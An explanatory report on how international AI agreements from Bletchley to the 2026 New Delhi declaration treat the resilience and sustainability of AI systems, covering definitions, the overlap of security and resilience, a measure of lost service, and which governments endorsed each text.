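# Resilience and Sustainability of AI Systems in International AI Safety Agreements

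## What do resilience and sustainability mean for AI, and what can fail?

Since the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments have set resilience and sustainability as goals for AI in a series of international texts, most of them voluntary. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and India. Broadly, resilience is the ability to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. Sustainability concerns whether people can keep building and running AI over the long term within environmental, economic and social limits. Both words are much older than AI and have several meanings, so two governments can sign the same sentence with different things in mind, such as power stations or public trust.

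The texts also differ in force. A treaty binds the states that ratify it under international law. A law, such as the European Union's AI Act, binds people and companies within one jurisdiction, where courts or regulators can enforce it. A voluntary declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, records what governments intend but creates no legal duty to act. An expert consensus sets out what scientists agree the evidence supports. The main one for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). More than 100 experts guided the work, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, but the report makes no policy recommendations and does not represent the views of those governments.

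### General-purpose AI and what it runs on

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. It includes large language models and the agents built on them, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. Developers make these models by deep learning. They pass huge amounts of text, images or sound through layers of simple connected units, and a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, which is one reason even developers often cannot predict how a model will behave. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and that there were almost a billion users in early 2026, so a great many people depend on relatively few companies.

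AI systems depend on physical infrastructure and the people who use them, as well as on companies. For example, a doctor might ask an AI assistant to summarise a patient's record. The assistant is an application, and the firm that sells it may well not own the model behind it. The application sends the request to a cloud service, which rents out computing over the internet. The cloud service runs the model in a data centre, a building full of networked servers. The servers contain specialised chips that need electricity, and many data centres also need water for cooling. The doctor then has to judge whether the summary is right, and the clinic has to cope if no summary arrives.

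Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, divide the middle of this chain into computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. In February 2026 they found that large US technology firms operate in all five layers, according to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. This concentration matters because services that are sold separately may depend on the same company. Ten clinics could buy ten different assistants that all run on one company's cloud, and an outage there could disable all ten. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly independent systems at once.

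Repairing one link does not necessarily restore the service, either. Bengio and colleagues give the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, where the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail.

### Three kinds of failure

A major AI failure is an event in which AI stops working, malfunctions or falls into the wrong hands, causing serious harm well beyond its immediate users.

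Suppose a heatwave forces a grid operator to cut power to a cluster of data centres, and the ambulance services of several cities lose the model that sorts their emergency calls. The AI has stopped even though the model has no defect, and the harm depends mostly on whether the dispatchers can still sort calls without it.

Suppose a developer ships an update, and the agent that fills orders for a pharmacy chain starts to confuse two units of measurement. This malfunction doesn't take the system down or slow its answers, so the harm grows until somebody notices.

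In cases of misuse, the AI does what its users want, but the harm can fall on people who have never used it. For example, a criminal group might use a model to find a flaw in a water company's control software and then shut down the pumps, leaving households without water.

These types of failure overlap. The obvious response to a malfunction is to switch the system off, which causes an outage for the pharmacies. If they have no fallback, meaning a tested way to continue without the AI, their managers have a reason to leave a faulty system running. A fallback for outages therefore also helps make it possible to stop a malfunction.

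Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their systemic risks are slow changes, such as job losses or weaker critical thinking, that are hard to describe as events. Under malfunctions, they cover unreliable output and loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. They give outages, the most obvious kind of failure, no heading of their own.

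### Where the idea of resilience comes from

The word "resilience" comes from the Latin *resilire*, to leap or rebound. Alexander (2013), in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*, traces it from Roman authors through Francis Bacon, who used it of echoes in 1625, to the Scottish engineer William Rankine, who applied it to steel beams in 1858. A beam survives a load partly because it is rigid and partly because it can bend. Alexander sees this as the root of the word's modern use in civil protection, since a society under stress also needs both the strength to resist and the flexibility to adapt.

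The ecologist Holling made the term "resilience" prominent, although others in his field had used it earlier. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguished resilience from stability, which his colleagues had tended to conflate. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. A system is more stable if it returns faster and fluctuates less. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still persist, with the same relationships among the system's parts.

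Holling's best example is the spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada that is very rare for decades at a time. When a run of unusually dry years coincides with a mature forest, its population explodes and it kills much of the balsam fir. Spruce and birch survive better, and young fir grows back beneath them. Without the outbreaks, the fir would crowd out the other trees. The budworm's population is very unstable, but these swings allow the insect and all three kinds of tree to persist.

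He also compared the state of an ecosystem to a ball rolling in a bowl with a slice cut out of the rim. Stability depends on the slope near the bottom, which governs how quickly the ball settles. Resilience depends on the size of the region from which the ball still comes back, and on how high the lowest point of the gap lies above the bottom. If the ball passes through the gap, it does not return, which represents a species going extinct. A system can therefore also be stable without being resilient. In the Great Lakes, heavy fishing brought in large catches for long periods, and then several stocks collapsed and did not recover when the fishing eased. The fishing industry could learn very little from years of steady catches about how close the stocks were to collapse.

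Holling concluded from this that planners should assume future events will be unexpected and build systems that can absorb them without precise forecasts. He returned to the distinction in the National Academy of Engineering's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), where he tied the engineering sense of resilience to efficiency and the ecological sense to persistence.

Disaster managers adopted the word "resilience" and changed its meaning. GSDRC's *Disaster resilience on the international agenda* recounts that the Hyogo Framework, which a UN conference adopted in 2005, called on governments to invest in disaster resilience. By 2009 the UN had defined resilience as the ability of a system, community or society to resist, absorb, accommodate to and recover from the effects of a hazard. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* repeats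 this definition in a footnote. The current version, in UNDRR's *Resilience* (2017), a terminology entry from the UN's disaster-risk office, adds "adapt to" and "transform".

The additions to the definition address the problem that a quick recovery can restore the old vulnerability. A flooded town that rebuilds the same houses on the same flood plain has recovered, but it is just as exposed as before. *Disaster Risk Resilience* (Graveline and Germain, 2022) describes how the field began with resisting, bouncing back and recovering quickly, then moved beyond these aims for this reason. Alexander is less comfortable with the resulting definition because it includes both restoring an equilibrium and leaving it for a new one, which are potentially contradictory aims.

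### What has to be resilient, and to what

Bengio and colleagues apply these earlier ideas to AI. They define a society as resilient when its systems can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the harm that general-purpose AI may cause. For instance, an organisation can resist an AI-assisted cyberattack by requiring more than a password at login. It absorbs the attack by isolating infected machines and using backups to keep critical operations going, recovers by restoring data from offline copies, and adapts by reporting the incident so that others can learn from it.

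Bengio and colleagues use "resist" in that list broadly, to cover any measure that makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, to keep dangerous sequences from would-be attackers, then counts as a resilience measure, though most people would call it prevention. A government that promises resilience could therefore mean either that it will stop certain harms or that it expects them and will cope.

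Resilience can mean three things, depending on what is supposed to survive. System resilience is an AI system's ability to keep its essential functions, or fail safely, when conditions change. It overlaps with security, the protection of AI systems and their data against theft, tampering and attack, but a system can also fail without an attacker. Infrastructure resilience applies to the power, data centres, chips, networks and cloud services that AI systems run on. Societal resilience applies to the institutions, services and people that bear the harm. In the water company example, system and infrastructure resilience would not help the households without water, because the criminals' model was working and its servers were well supplied.

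Resilience at one level can weaken it at another. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) points out that when companies integrate a technology into critical infrastructure, society becomes more exposed to that technology's failure. A very dependable AI system probably makes this worse in one respect, because an ambulance service whose model has not failed in three years will find it hard to justify drills for working without it.

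Simons and colleagues add that resilience is always resilience to a given threat, and warn that the term may otherwise become an empty buzzword. Resilience is also not easy to measure. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) split it into vulnerability (the background conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (what the society can do in the immediate aftermath) and adaptive capacity (what it does over years to reduce the risk). They applied this framework to Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They could identify gaps, such as medical stockpiles, but without an agreed baseline or comparable scores for other countries, they could not readily tell whether Australia was resilient enough.

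### What sustainability refers to

Sustainability has a shorter history and is, if anything, used more loosely. Owe and Baum's *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* traces the word to a 1713 German forestry treatise on how much timber one can cut and still have a forest. The modern sense comes mainly from the Brundtland Report of 1987, which called for development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. Later writers commonly describe sustainability as having three pillars: environmental, economic and social.

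For AI, the three pillars raise separate questions. In *Sustainability of Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, De Martino, Lambiase and colleagues (2025) define environmental sustainability in terms of a system's energy use, emissions and the rest of its ecological footprint. Economic sustainability is about whether the system stays financially viable over its life. Social sustainability is about fairness, inclusion and well-being, which they link to durability because people are less likely to trust, adopt or maintain a system they find discriminatory or opaque. After interviewing eight engineers and surveying 203 practitioners, they found that awareness of these issues far exceeded systematic efforts to address them.

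Owe and Baum doubt that the pillars are very useful, because economic activity is social activity and some pollution disperses so fast that it hardly affects later generations. They also checked what writers on AI ethics mean by "sustainability". Of 84 published sets of AI principles, 11 mentioned it. Seven of those used the word for the environment, three for keeping the AI system itself going, and one for social development. Nine gave no time scale, and none stated how much effort sustainability deserves. The sample is small and predates the summits, but it shows that a commitment to "sustainable AI" specifies little without further detail.

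The term "sustainable AI" is also ambiguous, which causes more trouble than the pillars do. In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) distinguished AI for sustainability, meaning the use of AI towards goals such as clean energy, from the sustainability of AI, meaning the resources used and harm done in developing and running the technology. A government could fund flood-forecasting models and announce progress on sustainable AI while its data centres' emissions rise. In *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) add a third category, in which the use of AI itself causes damage. They cite an industry estimate that AI and digitalisation can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20 per cent, which could raise demand for both. The international agreements mostly treat the sustainability of AI itself as a matter of energy, water and emissions.

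Resilience and sustainability sometimes support each other. A data centre that needs less water is less exposed to drought, and a provider with sound finances is less likely to shut down and leave its customers without service. They also conflict when efficiency is at odds with persistence, a distinction Holling drew. A second data centre kept ready in case the first fails uses chips, money and some electricity all year, even though it isn't needed in most years.

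## How does resilience differ from security?

Security is about stopping attackers, while resilience is about how much of a service survives any disruption and how soon the rest recovers. A hospital's AI system can be very secure and still fail in a heatwave, and a well-prepared hospital can keep treating patients after an attacker disables its AI system. Engineers distinguish both ideas from safety, robustness and reliability. The main standards bodies define all five terms but disagree about whether resilience is part of security or the other way round.

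### Five related properties

Much of the vocabulary for AI comes from the *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023 and is now revising. The framework took several definitions from *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary by two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. A hospital that uses an AI system to sort scans, so that radiologists look at the most urgent ones first, can illustrate how the definitions differ.

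ISO/IEC defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The sorting system is reliable if it ranks scans correctly day after day on the hospital's usual scanners. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, such as a new scanner with grainier images. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, adds that a robust system should behave in ways that limit harm to people in an unexpected setting.

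A system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A system can run for a year without a fault and still be unsafe, for example if its designers never required it to look for a rare kind of stroke.

ISO/IEC define security as "resistance to intentional, unauthorized act(s) designed to cause harm or damage". Accidents and authorized acts are therefore not security failures, even when they cause the hospital to lose its sorting system. For example, a burst pipe could flood the server room, or the supplier could exercise its right to withdraw the model when the contract ends.

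The same vocabulary defines resilience in two ways. For the governance of organisations, it is the ability to anticipate and adapt to, resist, or quickly recover from a disruptive event, natural or man-made. For systems, it is the capability to maintain functions and structure through internal and external change, and to "degrade gracefully" when necessary. A system degrades gracefully if it loses its functions gradually, ideally the least important first. For example, the sorting system might stop ranking routine scans but still flag suspected strokes.

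| Property | Main question | Causes it covers | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the system work as required in the expected conditions? | Wear, faults and load within the planned range | Normal running |
| Robustness | Does it still work well in unusual or hostile conditions? | Odd inputs, overload, new settings, some attacks | During the stress, before performance drops |
| Safety | Can it endanger people, property or the environment? | Any cause, including a system that works as designed | From design onwards |
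| Security | Can someone without permission damage it or take what it holds? | Deliberate attack | Mainly before and during an attack |
| Resilience | How much service remains, and how soon does the rest return? | Attack, accident, overload, withdrawal of service | During and after the disruption, if people have prepared |

The rows for robustness and resilience overlap most. Roughly, a robust system maintains its performance under stress, while a resilient one may perform worse but limits the drop and recovers.

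Translation also complicates international texts. ISO's *Security and resilience* (2025), another vocabulary standard, notes that many languages have a single word for "safety" and "security". German uses *Sicherheit* for both, and the word appears in the standard's own German title. Two delegations could therefore agree on a sentence about AI safety while one of them takes it to mean protection against hackers.

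### Does security include resilience?

In its AI framework, NIST treats resilience as part of security, which also covers ways to avoid, protect against, respond to or recover from attacks. It discusses the two under one heading, "Secure and Resilient", and calls them related but distinct. NIST first defines resilience broadly, as the ability to withstand unexpected events or changes, or to maintain functions and degrade "safely and gracefully" (NIST added "safely" to the ISO/IEC wording). It then narrows the definition to the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event.

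Treating resilience as part of security is difficult to reconcile with NIST's description of a secure AI system as one that keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Resilience includes recovering from accidents such as a burst pipe in a server room, and a pump that clears the water does not prevent unauthorised access.

NIST's wider work on cybersecurity also includes recovery. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), draft guidance for NIST, lists the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A security team that follows this framework is responsible for restoring the service as well as keeping attackers out. The newest draft vocabulary for AI security, which NIST released in November, is narrower and classifies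 attacks on AI systems, especially agents, and ways to mitigate them (NIST, 2026).

One definition in European law, which the German research organisation Fraunhofer records, instead treats security as part of resilience. It says the resilience of a "critical entity" (an organisation that runs an essential service) includes its ability to prevent and protect against incidents as well as to absorb and recover from them, so a firewall counts as a resilience measure.

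ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a standard published in June, similarly describes resilience broadly, as the capabilities to avoid, withstand and recover from adversity. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), counts security threats among the adversities. The draft's resilience techniques include deceiving an adversary and "least privilege", which means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. Security engineers use both techniques too. The draft describes avoiding adversity as the most recent addition to the meaning of resilience. It does not claim that resilience ranks above security, and it disclaims any hierarchy among the qualities it compares.

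*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), NIST's guidance for engineers, gives the most careful treatment. It defines "cyber resiliency" as the ability of a system that depends on computing to prepare for, keep working through, recover from and adapt to attacks and other stresses. The Philippine energy department used the same definition in a 2025 circular, according to the glossary entry *cyber resilience* from Philippine Energy Law Terms.

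Ross and colleagues write that how cyber resiliency relates to security depends on the definition of security, and they consider two that NIST already uses. If security is the condition that results from maintaining protective measures, such as deterrence, prevention, detection and recovery, it overlaps with cyber resiliency but does not contain it. If security is freedom from conditions that can cause unacceptable loss of assets, cyber resiliency can be a speciality within security engineering, because the ability to carry out a task is itself an asset. They add that many practitioners use neither definition and focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information.

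Resilience differs from ordinary security mainly in its starting assumption, which is that a skilled attacker will get in, may stay for months and may never be noticed. Engineers therefore try to keep the essential work going anyway, sometimes by sacrificing less important parts of the system to contain the damage. In Nextgov's *NIST Updates Cyber Resiliency Guide to Account for Increasingly Sophisticated Threats* (2021), Ross compared this to a house whose owner still tries to keep burglars out, but where any who get through the front door find a vault or a safe in every room.

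Security and resilience are best treated as overlapping, since each covers something the other does not. A thief who copies a model has breached its security even if service continues, and a flood can end a service without any breach of security. The definition matters in practice because a supplier's promise of security in the narrow ISO/IEC sense does not cover floods.

### Measuring lost service

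The standard measure of lost resilience compares the service people should have had with the service they got. Let *Q*(*t*) be the share of normal service still working at time *t*, so that 1 means everything works and 0 means nothing does. The loss, *L*, is the area between full service and actual service, from the start of the disruption (*t*₀) until full service returns (*t*₁):

$$L=\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\bigl(1-Q(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

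If time is measured in hours, *L* is in service-hours. Losing the whole service for one hour, or half of it for two hours, gives an *L* of one service-hour. For a given shock, a smaller *L* means greater resilience.

In a hypothetical example, the same attack locks two hospitals out of their computer systems. The first hospital has no fallback, so *Q* drops to 0 and stays there for 10 hours, until engineers restore everything at once. It loses 10 × 1 = 10 service-hours.

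The second hospital suffers the same attack but differs in resilience. Its staff switch immediately to a manual fallback that they have practised. Service falls to 60%, a shortfall of 0.4, then recovers in a straight line to 100% after 10 hours. The lost area is therefore a triangle of ½ × 10 × 0.4 = 2 service-hours.

The two hospitals look equal on recovery time, because both took 10 hours to return to normal, and on security, because neither kept the attackers out. The second did better because its fallback limited the initial drop and let service improve during the repairs. If the first hospital had instead made its repairs twice as fast, it would still have lost 5 service-hours.

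The measure is close to a definition from MCEER, an American earthquake engineering centre, quoted in Fraunhofer's *System Resilience*. MCEER defines resilience as the ability to reduce the chance of a shock, absorb it if it occurs, and recover quickly. Absorbing a shock makes the lost area shallower, and recovering quickly makes it narrower. The formula leaves out reducing the chance of a shock because it describes one disruption at a time.

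Comparing the value of security and resilience therefore also requires knowing how often disruptions happen. Suppose attackers succeed against the first hospital once every five years and against the second once a year. Both hospitals then lose an average of 2 service-hours a year, although the first has better security and the second has better resilience.

However, the averages don't show that a hospital can usually cope better with five partial disruptions than with 10 hours of no service. Events with the same loss can also differ greatly in severity. A hospital loses 2 service-hours if everything stops for two hours or if it runs at 98% for 100 hours, though patients might hardly notice the latter.

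Managers can deal with this by setting thresholds alongside the total. ISO defines two useful ones, the minimum level of service that an organisation finds acceptable and the maximum tolerable period of disruption, after which the harm becomes unacceptable. If an emergency department cannot safely run below half its normal capacity, the second hospital's fallback at 60% is acceptable but a total outage of two hours is not, even though the formula gives the same loss for both.

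The result also depends on what *Q* counts. If it counts only whether the computers are running, a system that gives wrong answers all day scores a perfect 1. Counting patients treated correctly would reveal the loss, but only once somebody had found the errors. The theft of every patient's records may leave *L* at 0. The formula is most useful for comparing two ways to prepare for the same shock, and much less useful for grading a hospital overall. BSI's *ISO 22316 Security and Resilience*, a page from the British standards body, similarly describes organisations as only "more or less resilient", with no absolute measure.

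### Where the aims conflict

Many measures improve both security and resilience. An offline copy of a hospital's records is out of an intruder's reach and also survives a fire in the server room. Other measures improve one but weaken the other.

After an attack, a hospital knows how the intruders got in, which defences failed and how well the fallback worked. Other hospitals could use this information to prepare, but it would also help attackers until those hospitals had fixed the same flaw. NIST lists documenting risks, based on evidence from incidents, among the practices that make AI safer, but it also tells organisations to consider the need to safeguard proprietary information. It does not say how to choose between openness and secrecy. One compromise is to immediately warn everyone who runs the affected system and publish the technical details after they have had time to fix it. Lessons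 about the fallback are generally less useful to attackers, so there is less reason to withhold them.

Central control conflicts with diversity. A security team's job is easier when every department uses the same model from one supplier, because the team has fewer accounts to manage and only one system to watch. But a single fault in that model can then affect every department at once.

Ross and colleagues describe drawbacks to both identical and diverse spare equipment. Remote backup servers built like the main server are vulnerable to the same malware, so identical spares are worth much less. Diverse spares resist attacks well, but they also increase the "attack surface", the points where an attacker can try to get in, and monitoring tools have to handle several kinds of equipment. Dividing a network into segments involves a similar trade-off, since it limits how far an intruder can spread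 but can also limit what monitoring tools can detect. A second supplier is therefore a better investment for a hospital that has the resources to monitor both systems properly.

Speed is another source of conflict. Attackers can exploit a flaw until users install a patch, an update that fixes it. In July 2026, after a breach at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, the head of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, told vendors that are slow to patch to stay out of government. His warning appears in a headline on the page of Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026).

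But updates can also introduce faults, as in the earlier example of the pharmacy agent that began to confuse two units of measurement. If a supplier sends a faulty patch to every customer on the same day, their systems may all fail together. Testing each patch on a few machines first limits the damage but leaves the others exposed for longer.

Even a faultless update may interrupt the service. Ross and colleagues discuss regularly reloading a machine's software from a trusted copy, which removes any malware, but this works only if the organisation can tolerate the downtime. A good fallback makes the conflict between securing a system and keeping it running much less severe. A hospital that can manage for an hour without its AI system can patch it the same night instead of waiting for a quiet weekend.

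Keeping a service running during an emergency can also require staff to relax security deliberately. Suppose a hospital's medicine cabinets depend on a system that checks staff logins, and that system fails. Keeping the cabinets locked protects the medicine but leaves patients without it, while letting anyone open them keeps the ward running but makes theft easier. Ross and colleagues accept that a system may need to operate temporarily in an unsafe or insecure state to continue or rebuild its service. They call systems that stay secure throughout a disruption "securely resilient", and those that keep going with only partial security or none "resilient otherwise". The hospital can at least decide in advance who may open the cabinets, and for how long.

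### Is security a precondition of resilience?

One reply to these conflicts is that resilience depends on security, so an organisation should get its security right first. Ross and colleagues support the premise, since their methods assume a basic foundation of security and reliability, and some of their techniques work only if the ordinary security controls do. Backups are the clearest example. An attacker may choose poorly protected backup servers as the best place to plant malware, and the hospital would then restore the malware along with its data.

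Precautions against accidents don't always work against attackers, either. Engineers often use a simple checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to detect accidental corruption. But an attacker can change the file and recalculate the checksum to match, so protection against attack requires a cryptographic code with a digital signature. The second hospital's fallback has the same weakness. If intruders had spent weeks altering the records that staff use to print their paper lists, the hospital would appear to be running at 60% while giving some patients the wrong drugs.

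The argument is convincing for attacks but much weaker for other causes. Better passwords would not help a hospital whose server room has flooded or whose supplier has withdrawn the model. Complete security cannot be the precondition either, because Ross and colleagues assume that a skilled attacker will eventually get in. Requiring it would mean that a hospital counted as resilient only when it had nothing to recover from.

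Resilience to attack requires that the means of recovery survive the attack. A hospital with a limited budget therefore has a reason to protect its backups and fallback records especially well, even before it has secured everything else. For backups, Ross and colleagues suggest making an attacker get through several distinct defences and login checks, a form of defence in depth.

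## What have governments agreed about resilient and sustainable AI?

Governments have promised in summit texts since 2024 to make AI more sustainable. In February 2026, the United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration in New Delhi with a section on resilience. These promises are all voluntary. No summit declaration defines resilience or requires governments to keep hospitals or power grids running when their AI fails. The closest thing to a binding duty is Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies only to individual AI systems.

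### From Bletchley to Paris

The first summit text dealt with prevention. Twenty-eight countries and the EU, including the US and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit (2023). They were mainly concerned that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They wanted developers to test these models and governments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The declaration does not mention resilience, and it uses "sustainable" to describe development and economic growth. A government that followed it fully would still have no plan for responding if an attacker used a model to help shut down a water company's pumps.

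At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU called for environmentally sustainable development and use of AI throughout a system's life cycle. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that introduced the word "resilience". They recognised "the importance of sustainability and resilience in the ecosystem for AI innovation" in the section on innovation, which is separate from the one on safety. The rest of the paragraph containing this phrase covers energy use, low-power chips, environmentally friendly data centres and retraining workers, but not outages, faults or recovery.

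The ministers seem to have had a wider discussion than this. According to Asia Business Daily, they discussed how to secure resilience against AI's possible side effects on energy, the environment and employment. Resilience here means society's ability to cope with shocks caused by AI, which is close to how Bengio and colleagues use the term in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The statement kept little of this discussion beyond advice on saving electricity.

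At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, participants dropped resilience and put sustainability in the title of their statement. Signatories of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) listed "making AI sustainable for people and the planet" among six priorities. They noted that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency. In *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli observed that signatories had stepped up their engagement on the environment without making substantial commitments. The signatories include 57 states (the published list names Estonia twice), international bodies and private organisations such as Hugging Face, but not the US or the UK.

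### The New Delhi declaration

India arranged the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in seven parts, which it called chakras. One part, "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency", is four sentences long. In it, signatories recognise AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources" and stress the importance of energy-efficient AI. It also covers affordable AI, which may widen access and speed up local innovation. Signatories accept a separate set of voluntary principles as a guide to making AI systems resilient and efficient. They also "take note" of a playbook on resilient AI infrastructure, which they describe as a reference resource.

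In UN General Assembly practice, to "take note" of a document signals neither approval nor disapproval. New Delhi was not a UN meeting, but a government that disliked the playbook could sign the declaration without much discomfort. The voluntary principles have slightly stronger standing because signatories accepted them as a guide. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report from India's state broadcaster, gave this prominence. Neither document creates a duty, and the declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

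Robustness and security come under a separate heading, "Secure and Trusted AI", so the resilience section covers only resources. Newspaper readers could easily have missed this. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) opened by reporting that dozens of countries had called for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and resilient". Most people would take that to mean AI that withstands faults and attacks, and would not connect it with electricity costs.

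The New Delhi declaration omits one resilience problem that speakers raised at the summit. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because an outside provider could withdraw its service at any moment. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported his speech and a complaint from Mark Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, that people urgently discussed risks such as loss of control in the corridors but the official outcome left them out. Leading AI companies voluntarily committed at the summit to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test them better in under-represented languages, but neither commitment addresses failure.

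#### Who endorsed it

The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February: 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Three days later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives 92 countries plus the two organisations, which does not match the official count.

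This is the widest support for any text in the summit series. Russia, which had not endorsed the earlier texts, endorsed this one, as did Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Since governments in open conflict with each other could all endorse it, the text probably requires very little of any of them.

However, seven of the 57 states that signed in Paris did not endorse the New Delhi text: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. India brought in the US, the UK and Russia, but did not secure the support of Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies.

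### Two meanings of resilience

The summit's Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* defines resilience as the ability of institutions, infrastructure, power supply and computing to "absorb rapid growth", adapt when conditions change and remain dependably useful in the long run. India led the group, with France as co-chair, and the chairman was the senior civil servant in India's power ministry. This may help to explain the emphasis on absorbing growth, since to somebody who runs a power system, AI is above all a large and fast-growing customer.

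Bengio and colleagues also use the verbs "absorb" and "adapt", but they apply them to harm from AI. The working group's definition applies them to growth and has no equivalent of "recover". This is consistent, since no one needs to recover from growth, but it leaves out recovery, the part of resilience that matters most after a failure.

A country that doubled its data-centre capacity in three years without blackouts or water shortages would do very well by the working group's definition. But Bengio and colleagues would not call it resilient if all its ambulance services sorted emergency calls with models on the same cloud and no dispatcher had practised without them, because a single outage could be a disaster. A poorer country with hardly any data centres, whose clinics practise working on paper every month, would do badly by the working group's definition, but Bengio and colleagues would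 call it resilient.

The two definitions overlap. The working group wants AI to grow while countries maintain "system stability" and protect essential services. A country that follows this advice may avoid the situation in the earlier example, where a heatwave forces the grid operator to cut power to a cluster of data centres. But the playbook mainly addresses the risk that data centres will take electricity and water that a hospital needs. Bengio and colleagues are also concerned about a hospital that has power but whose AI has failed or is giving wrong answers.

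Both meanings come from the same series of summits. Ministers in Seoul noted the publication of the scientific report's interim edition, and Bengio presented the 2026 edition in New Delhi, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) records. Nothing in the New Delhi declaration settles which meaning is right, so a minister who reports progress on its commitment to resilience could mean a new substation, while an audience that has read the scientific report expects emergency drills.

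### Why the US and UK refused to sign in Paris

The two refusals had different causes. Twycross (2025), a British minister, explained the UK's reasons in a public letter to a member of the House of Lords. She wrote that the UK agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. She also pointed out that the UK had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so the environmental language was evidently not the obstacle.

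Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was unconvinced. He said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

The US declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he argued against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime", gives some idea of them. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. The UK, broadly, wanted more in the text about governance and security.

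In Seoul, less than nine months before the Paris summit, the US had signed both the leaders' call for environmentally sustainable AI and the ministers' paragraph on sustainability and resilience. The language in Paris was not much stronger. The main change was that the Trump administration had taken office three weeks before the summit.

### Did the vague wording help in New Delhi?

The New Delhi declaration omits most of the words to which the US had reportedly objected. "Inclusive", "diversity", "environment", "climate" and "sustainable" never appear, although energy and natural resources do. The American position had not softened. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser and head of the US delegation, called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for bureaucracy. The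 US endorsed the declaration the same week, and the choice of words probably contributed to that decision.

References to AI safety also declined. Singh and colleagues counted 15 in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, 6 in the Paris text and none in the New Delhi text. They also report that the New Delhi summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration instead includes a "Trusted AI Commons".

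A later summit in New Delhi offers a rough comparison. In September 2026 India hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies there, and the leaders adopted a different New Delhi Declaration. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they recognised AI's opportunities for economic growth and "sustainable development". India was again the host, but this time the declaration included the word "sustainable" and the US did not have to sign it. The comparison is only suggestive, because "sustainable development" is a stock phrase in such texts and here describes a benefit of AI rather than a limit on it.

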